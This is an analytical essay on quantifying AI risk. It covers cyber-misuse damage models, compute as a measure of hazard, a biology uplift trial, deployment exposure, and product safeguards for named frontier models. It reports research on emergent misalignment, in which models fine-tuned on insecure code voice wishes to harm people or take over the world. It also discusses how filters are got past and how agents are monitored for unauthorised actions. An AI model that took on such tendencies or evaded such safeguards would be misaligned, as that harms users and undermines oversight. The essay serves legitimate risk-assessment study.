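Engineers in the nuclear industry use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version for AI systems. Nobody can list every hazard of a general-purpose system, so assessors sample the possibilities by going through the system aspect by aspect. They then trace causal chains forwards and backwards to quantify the risks, using probabilities they have to supply themselves. The framework also includes techniques for handling uncertainty, guidance on documenting the assessors' reasoning, and a workbook for carrying out the assessment.

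*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does give numerical estimates. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. The team objected that AI developers usually manage risk by testing a model for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards if its capabilities pass a threshold. Because nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

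The researchers instead estimate the yearly damage from a particular kind of attack:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They began by choosing nine scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs sending fake invoices to the most capable state hackers conducting espionage. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attacker, so a finding that AI increases the risk in most of the nine results partly from how they chose the scenarios.

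The next step was to estimate the damage without useful AI. One scenario is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, aimed at small businesses. The researchers assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The 6.4 percent is itself the product of the probabilities that a gang gets through each step of a successful attack. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They put the chance of spreading from one computer to the rest of the network at 65 percent, for example, and the chance of collecting the victim's files at 90 percent. As in the corrected calculation about the careless guards, each figure assumes that the previous step has worked, so the steps don't have to be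 independent.

To estimate the damage, the researchers assumed that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs, including lost business, add $650,000, about four-fifths of the total, and depend heavily on whether the victim has working backups. As a check, the researchers calculated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of ten members before expenses, which they considered plausible.

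To estimate what AI would change, the team used two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance of completing each step if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task and every easier one.

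They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts first worked alone, then met online to discuss their differences, and then revised their answers. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, and the process took so much time that the human experts covered no other scenario.

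For the remaining eight, the researchers prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers then combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The result is a spread of possible damage totals, which shows the uncertainty as well as the average.

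### How far to trust the estimates

Murray and colleagues estimated that expected damage would be higher in seven of the nine scenarios if attackers had the best AI available in October 2025, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. Models have become much stronger since then. The estimated totals were significantly higher still for attackers with a system that could solve every task in both test sets.

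In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, expected damage fell when attackers used the AI of the time. The simulated experts said the tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The researchers found another cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the ones used for the baseline. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so the decrease may be partly an artefact of the method.

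No single factor accounted for most of the change across scenarios. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly increased the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A test of how well a model hacks measures only some of these factors, and may be a poor guide to how many new criminals will be drawn in.

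The ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower. Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so halving each of three factors makes the total one-eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts, so the other eight scenarios may understate the damage.

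Nobody knows whether the human experts were right either. One estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value once attackers had AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged only 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts.

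The baselines are uncertain too, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks. New kinds of attack are especially difficult to estimate because their baseline is zero, which stays zero when multiplied, so an analyst has to guess the new level directly. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but suggest that publishing numbers is still worthwhile because experts can see exactly where they disagree. That is a reasonable defence, and the large disagreement over the number of attackers is one example.

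### Adding the defenders

Two simplifications in the SaferAI models could make a large difference. The models leave out defenders' responses, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they can get around the safeguards or because they use a modified model with public weights.

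An invented example shows how much defenders could change the result. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four companies a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. AI then lets each group make six attacks a year and raises the success rate to 8%. Later, the companies improve their defences and halve that rate to 4%.

| Situation | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
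|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 4 | 0.05 | $2 million | $20 million |
| With AI, old defences | 50 | 6 | 0.08 | $2 million | $48 million |
| With AI, better defences | 50 | 6 | 0.04 | $2 million | $24 million |

AI multiplies the damage by 2.4, because it multiplies the number of attempts by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.6. Murray and colleagues divide the increase between the factors in proportion to the logarithms of their multipliers, which attributes 46 percent to the extra attempts and 54 percent to the higher chance of success.

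Better defences remove $24 million of the $28 million in expected damage that AI added. A single attempt is now less likely to succeed than it was before AI, but total damage is still higher because there are 50% more attempts. To bring it back to $20 million, the companies would have to reduce the chance of success to about 0.033. The last two rows of the table involve the same model, with the same training compute and the same scores on any capability test, yet the expected damage in one row is twice that in the other.

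The numbers of groups and attempts describe the misuse, so they belong to hazard. The damage per success depends on what the victims have to lose and how well they recover, so it reflects exposure and vulnerability. The chance of success combines hazard and vulnerability, since it rises when attackers get better tools and falls when victims improve their defences. It can measure vulnerability only if the attacker stays the same. The example also holds the number of groups fixed, but attackers may respond to stronger defences by going elsewhere, an objection Cox raised to products of this kind.

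The other omission concerns safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest a further multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model. It should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose half of the 50 groups cannot get past the safeguards, and defences have not improved. The 25 groups with AI cause $24 million of damage, and the other 25 carry on as before and cause $10 million, for a total of $34 million. Multiplying $48 million by one half would give $24 million, which leaves out the $10 million of damage caused by the groups without AI.

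### Whether a model has a hazard of its own

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines a hazard differently from the disaster agencies. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she defines it as a state of a whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. For example, a hospital might be in a hazardous state if its AI agent can delete patient records without anyone's approval. Describing that state requires facts about the agent's permissions, the staff and their procedures as well as the model. A model stored on a disk has no hazard by this definition. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied this tradition to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

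The objection also concerns causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika, drawing on Leveson's work, warn against the older assumption that a root cause sets off a sequence of events ending in failure. In complex systems, causes can reinforce one another or act indirectly, and safety, on this view, emerges from the whole arrangement of people and machines. For instance, a company under pressure from competitors may cut its safety team, and operators who see too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. These are not steps in an attack, so they would not appear in a chain like the one for ransomware.

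Part of the disagreement is about the definition of "hazard". Under ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the UN terminology, a tank of chlorine can be a hazard. In Leveson's terms, the hazard would be a state, such as chlorine escaping into an occupied room. Under either definition, a chemist can measure how poisonous chlorine is at a given dose. Capability is similar, in that evaluators can measure what a model does with specified tools, instructions and time, and compare two models under the same conditions.

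The rest of the objection is substantive, and it means a regulator can't give each model a fixed hazard score and multiply it by any exposure. A model that refuses dangerous requests on its developer's website may stop refusing once its weights are public and someone has retrained it, in which case wider access has increased both the hazard and the exposure. The estimates in the invented example have the same limitation. The 0.08 chance of success applies to certain groups using a certain tool against certain defences, and would need re-estimating if any of these changed.

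The decomposition still works as a set of separate questions about a stated deployment. An analyst can ask what happens if one factor changes while the others stay the same, and can revise the others if they change too. Pressures such as competition and alarm fatigue help explain why the factors change over time. Multiplying the factors gives the risk at one moment, but cannot alone predict those changes.

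The decomposition sorts protective measures by whether they act on the model (hazard), on access and permissions (exposure) or on the affected system (vulnerability). For example, requiring a person to approve an agent's payments lowers exposure, while a bank's fraud checks lower vulnerability.

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme, monitoring always counts as reducing exposure, but under the rule just given, what it reduces depends on who acts on the warning. A developer that detects an attack and suspends the attacker's account has reduced exposure. The hospital under attack reduces its own vulnerability if it detects the attack and disconnects the affected server before the damage spreads.

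## Hazard: what a model can and tends to do

Training compute has the best chance of measuring hazard, out of the three factors, because compute goes into making the model itself. But several steps separate compute from a harmful event, and compute predicts the early steps fairly well and the last ones hardly at all. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, which brings broader ability, including some dangerous skills. A dangerous skill matters if it helps someone do what they could not have done otherwise, and harm occurs only when someone misuses the model or the model malfunctions.

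### From compute to general capability

A language model in training assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it always gives it one half. If developers keep the design and the kind of data the same and add compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve, so they can forecast a large model's loss by training a few small ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, describe research on this relationship as well established, but research on how particular abilities grow with scale as "significantly muddier".

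A low loss harms nobody, so the next question is how compute relates to what a model can do. Researchers need a measure of ability that works for weak and strong models alike. No single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, will do, because weak models score near zero on the hard ones and strong models near 100 percent on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks using one formula:

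score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Training compute plays no part in the fit. When the researchers then plotted capability against compute, they found roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

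C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the rate at which capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe, average 0.168. At that rate, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that led this work, maintains an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Within a model family such as Llama 3.1, compute is a good guide to capability. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scores 115, the one with 70 billion scores 125, and the one with 405 billion scores 129.

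Training compute can rank models from different families in the wrong order. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. GPT-4.5 nevertheless scores 138 on the index, 12 points below GPT-5.

Compute more reliably predicts the best performance that developers can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a performance ceiling, a level near the top of what models trained with a given amount of compute reach after post-training. This ceiling rises consistently with compute. The accuracy of models without post-training does not rise consistently, and a model often does worse than one from another family trained with less compute. A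 regulator who wants to know what skilled developers could get a model to do has good reason to care about the ceiling, and this is probably the best argument for compute thresholds.

The evidence is most limited for the strongest models, because their developers rarely disclose training compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) omits many of the top performers, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates.

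### The same capability for less compute

As algorithms and data improve, developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. Researchers express this change as a yearly gain in efficiency. If a capability took 10^25 FLOP last year and takes a third of that now, efficiency has tripled.

Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing by k and taking the exponential converts this into compute:

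e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year, but this estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no gain to 50-fold depending on which Llama family supplies k. The Llama 3.1 models give a low k, so compute explains less of the improvement and better methods must explain more, which puts the yearly gain at 20-fold.

Other estimates are similarly imprecise. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three figures that all imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Anson Ho, lists central estimates from threefold to twentyfold. Ho's own guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the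 true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, though he says the guess could easily change.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. That figure mostly reflects a different quantity, the compute needed to run a trained model at a fixed standard. It still matters for hazard, because when a model is cheaper to run, someone misusing it can make more attempts for the same money.

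Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. The table shows how the compute requirement changes over three years for capabilities that now require 10^25 FLOP (the EU threshold) and 10^26 FLOP (the California threshold).

| Yearly gain | Fall in three years | Needs 10^25 FLOP now | Needs 10^26 FLOP now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
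| 10x | 1,000-fold | 10^22 | 10^23 |

If the training compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, matching a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, would take less than half of 10^23 FLOP after three years. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign of a general-purpose model. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 after about 25 months if the requirement fell threefold a year, and after about 15 months if it fell sixfold.

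The models above a fixed compute threshold also become more capable as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that three more years of better methods would add 0.89 units to a model trained with the same 10^25 FLOP, most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The leading models in their data gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for roughly half of the progress and added compute for the rest. Tadepalli cites a similar split, 46 percent, for growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

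Algorithmic progress may not continue at its past rate, and it may not benefit everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gain to two changes. The first was replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. The paper suggests that for someone with only 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of 20, compared with several thousand at the frontier.

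If that is right, some of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that helped more as developers scaled up, and the 216-fold fall is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the frontier figures are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. The contribution of better data is also an estimate taken from other research, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for the larger part of the improvement.

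### Reinforcement learning, distillation and computation at the time of use

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It is the main method behind reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1, which it made by further training the same base model, mostly with reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133 on the ECI and R1 scores 140. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

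It is hard to say how much of this comes from reinforcement learning because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months. One of the four measures it examined, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Reinforcement learning counts towards training compute, so a threshold can in principle capture it. But developers publish too little about their spending on post-training for outsiders to establish how much capability each unit of it adds.

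Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. The usual way of counting training compute includes only the small model's training and leaves out the compute used for the large one. Distillation alone cannot take a developer beyond the best existing model, so a threshold should still catch the first model to reach a new level of capability, but it may well miss smaller models distilled from it.

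Finally, whoever runs a model can use more computation on each task by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the time of use, suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 when it can make repeated attempts, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that longer runs can make performance worse, and that extra computation helps little on some kinds of task. It recommends that evaluators report a curve of performance against computation used instead of a single score. A training-compute figure can't reflect these effects, because the operator chooses how much computation to use on each task after training ends.

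### From general capability to a dangerous skill

Regulators worry about specific abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or planning work with pathogens. Most abilities rise together. Epoch AI calculated how closely each benchmark follows the ECI and found a median correlation of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46. High correlations are expected because the index is built from those same benchmarks.

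Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score, 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics, but Fable 5.1 scored higher on the index for software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in older models and took them as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. Training compute does not indicate which skills a developer has chosen to work on.

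A particular skill can also appear quickly even when general capability rises smoothly. A hypothetical test of a dangerous skill might have a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 5 in Ho and colleagues' formula. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would score 1 percent on it, GPT-4.5 (2.09) would score 11 percent, and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 68 percent. Someone who saw only the first two scores could easily have failed to expect the third.

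Researchers have to estimate the difficulty of a real test from models' scores, and the estimate is poor until some models start to do well. So nobody can work out in advance how much training compute a new skill will require. A legislature that sets a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is choosing a level of general capability and hoping that the dangerous skills appear above it.

### From a skill to uplift

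Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve without it, so testing the model alone can't measure it. In biology, a model's test scores can be a poor guide to uplift. The best language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but much laboratory work depends on manual skill and on recognising when something looks wrong.

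Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial on this question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The other 76 had only the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

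The primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 percent of that group) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results slightly favored the group with language models. They got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Because so few people had finished, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If their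 statistical model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval).

The finding of no significant difference is compatible with language models giving novices no help, hindering them somewhat, or doubling their chances of completing the central tasks. In a group of 77, a doubling would mean nine or ten successes instead of about five. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting such an effect, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

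The trial does rule out some of what people had expected. The researchers had planned for 40 percent of the participants with language models to succeed, or about 31 of the 77, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 27 percent, or about 21. Only four did, so mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. But the planners and forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed without the models, at 19 and 12 percent respectively. Both groups expected the models to slightly more than double the success rate, and an effect of that size is still within the confidence interval. The trial therefore shows that they underestimated how hard the work is, but gives little reason to revise their estimate of how much the models help.

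An estimate of risk depends on the ratio as well as the low success rate. If the number of people attempting something dangerous stays the same, a ratio of 1.42 means 42 percent more successes. The trial could not show whether AI would encourage more people to try. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not test what a trained biologist could do with the same tools.

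The way participants used the models may have limited the benefit. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. More practised users, or models that need less skilful prompting, might produce a different result. The strongest model in the trial was probably GPT-5, which became available partway through, and by September 2026 the top ECI score was 16 points above GPT-5's. The trial did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so it cannot show how fast uplift grows with capability or compute.

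### From uplift to an event

A model that gives substantial uplift leads to misuse only if someone wants to misuse it. A model's capability can affect how many people do, as in the cyberattack scenarios where AI mainly increased the number of attackers. But how many people want to extort a hospital or release a pathogen depends mostly on factors that have little to do with how models are trained.

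Accidents and malfunctions depend partly on a model's propensities. A small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, can change these. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

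The share of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20 percent on eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code in 43 steps, and trained a second copy on secure code for comparison, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and another AI model graded the completions from 0 to 10. When one sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the copy trained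 on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three others showed it in one run, and seven showed it in neither. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.1 points on the ten-point scale in one run and 4.4 in the other, while Qwen3-235B lost between 1.0 and 1.2.

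Other training data produce emergent misalignment more readily than insecure code does. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time after medical training and never after training on insecure code. The result also depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict its answers afterward.

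Some of the measured change may not be misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models for eight kinds of behaviour and found that all eight models also became less coherent. A model that has become worse at answering can score worse without having acquired any new tendency.

Developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in seven runs on open models, and in five of them they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. Zhang and colleagues, however, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well, so safety may require giving up some performance on the task. Early stopping also doesn't help when the person fine-tuning the model doesn't know about the problem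 or doesn't care.

Fine-tuning can change behaviour in this way while adding very little to the compute figure. The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If each of the 5,400 examples is 500 tokens long, fine-tuning adds at most 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 2.7 × 10^6 tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. This raises the total by less than one part in three million. California's count includes fine-tuning, but no threshold could detect an addition that small.

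Compute may be indirectly connected with propensity through model size. Schreiber and Goldstein tested one way of provoking misbehaviour in 13 models and found a correlation of 0.67 between the number of parameters and the strength of the effect, which was consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models may be easier to provoke into misbehaving, but not that they behave worse as released.

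### The part of hazard that compute tracks

Training compute tracks general capability among models built at about the same time by similar methods. For those models, high compute is a reasonable basis for a closer look, and *Beyond Training* accepts thresholds as a preliminary screen of this kind. Compute becomes less informative as methods improve, and it predicts specific dangerous skills poorly. There are too few trials to say how well it predicts uplift. It is close to useless for predicting propensity and intent, since two copies of a model with practically the same training compute can respond to a betrayal in entirely different ways.

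## Exposure: who and what a model can reach

Most of a model's exposure comes after training, when its developer and customers open accounts, grant permissions and build products on it. A model can answer questions for a few dozen researchers one month and run a hospital's appointment system the next, with no change in its training compute.

### Users, bystanders, systems and dependants

Suppose one clerk at a housing association uses a model to sort 3,000 applications for flats. This adds one to the count of active users, a measure some laws on online platforms already rely on. But if the model sorts the applications badly, it mostly hurts the applicants, who may never learn that the clerk used it. Users can also be harmed, for example by bad advice or when they turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

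The applicants, like people who receive AI-written scam emails, are exposed through someone else's use of a model. The developer cannot count them directly because they have no accounts with it. The closest measure is the volume of the model's outputs. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on a computer, it is the number of actions. An analyst has to break this figure down by purpose, because 3,000 decisions about housing matter more than 3,000 birthday poems.

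The association might then let the model reject applicants and email them without the clerk's approval. There are still only one user and 3,000 applicants, but the model can now act on the database and the email account, so its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them. This kind of exposure depends on the model's permissions, which determine which accounts, files and networks it can use and whether it can only read them or can also send, pay, change and delete.

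Suppose 40 housing associations buy the same software. If it wrongly marks someone as a bad tenant, all 40 may turn that person away, and if the service goes down, all 40 stop processing applications. The relevant measure is the share of a sector that relies on one provider.

| Who or what is exposed | Measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the model | Active users per month | The developer, and any company that resells access |
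| People affected by others' use | Outputs or agent actions, by purpose | The developer knows the volume, and the organisation using the model knows whom it affects |
| Systems the model can act on | Permissions held | The organisation that runs the agent |
| Organisations that depend on the model | Share of a sector relying on one provider | Each provider knows its own customers, but someone would have to combine the lists |

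Nobody has all four figures. Some of them may not exist once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines without telling the developer.

An analyst also cannot add the four together, because exposure has to match the type of harm, as in the flood example. Estimating wrongful rejections requires the number of applicants, and estimating the damage from a leak requires the number of records the model can open.

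### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released the same model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and therefore the same training compute. Fable is for general use, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offers it to all customers. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

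Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse work in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second AI model. The probe and the second model together determine whether to block the request. If it is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the safeguards were triggered so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

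With the safeguards off, Mythos did far better than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. In one test, models had to turn crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

The filters are separate from the model's weights, but they count here as a safeguard that lowers hazard because they change what the product will do for a given user. Vetting lowers exposure. Anthropic therefore released the less hazardous product widely and limited the more hazardous one to a small number of people.

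This arrangement depends on the filters. Anthropic describes getting past them as "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and even a very low failure rate matters when a product has many users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 vetted people have access to the full capabilities and 20 million people use the general version. If 1 in 10,000 of those 20 million gets past the filters, another 2,000 unvetted people have the full capabilities.

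Mythos also reaches customers indirectly. It powers Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Claude Security is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. These customers can have Mythos scan their code but have no direct access to the model, so whether they count as its users depends on the definition. Direct access is also set to widen. Anthropic already runs a vetting programme for life scientists who want to use Mythos and plans to add one for cybersecurity "in the near future". For now, according to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to a set of organisations in the United States.

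### Restricting part of a model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Some of OpenAI's precautions lowered hazard. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts to trick it in OpenAI's own test set, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop an agent when it appears to be doing something unauthorised.

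Other precautions limited exposure. OpenAI opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders have no list from which to measure this part of Astra's exposure.

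The rest of the model reached people in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI would release Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then within days to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing model, to Astra's safety documentation. Dots can act while their users are asleep, so they probably increased the number of actions the model takes and the permissions people grant it, in addition to any increase in users.

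| Version | What it will do (hazard) | Who can use it (exposure) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity | The general public |
| Mythos 5.1, used directly | Answers more of those requests | Vetted people and organisations |
| Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security | Scans code and suggests repairs | All Claude Enterprise customers |
| Astra, general release | Refuses harmful cyber requests, with extra monitoring | Paying ChatGPT customers and developers |
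| Astra, advanced cyber functions | Carries out advanced cybersecurity work | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue members |

A capability score also applies to one of these rows. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra measure what it can do with Daybreak Blue access, and OpenAI notes that they don't describe the default version.

### Exposure before release

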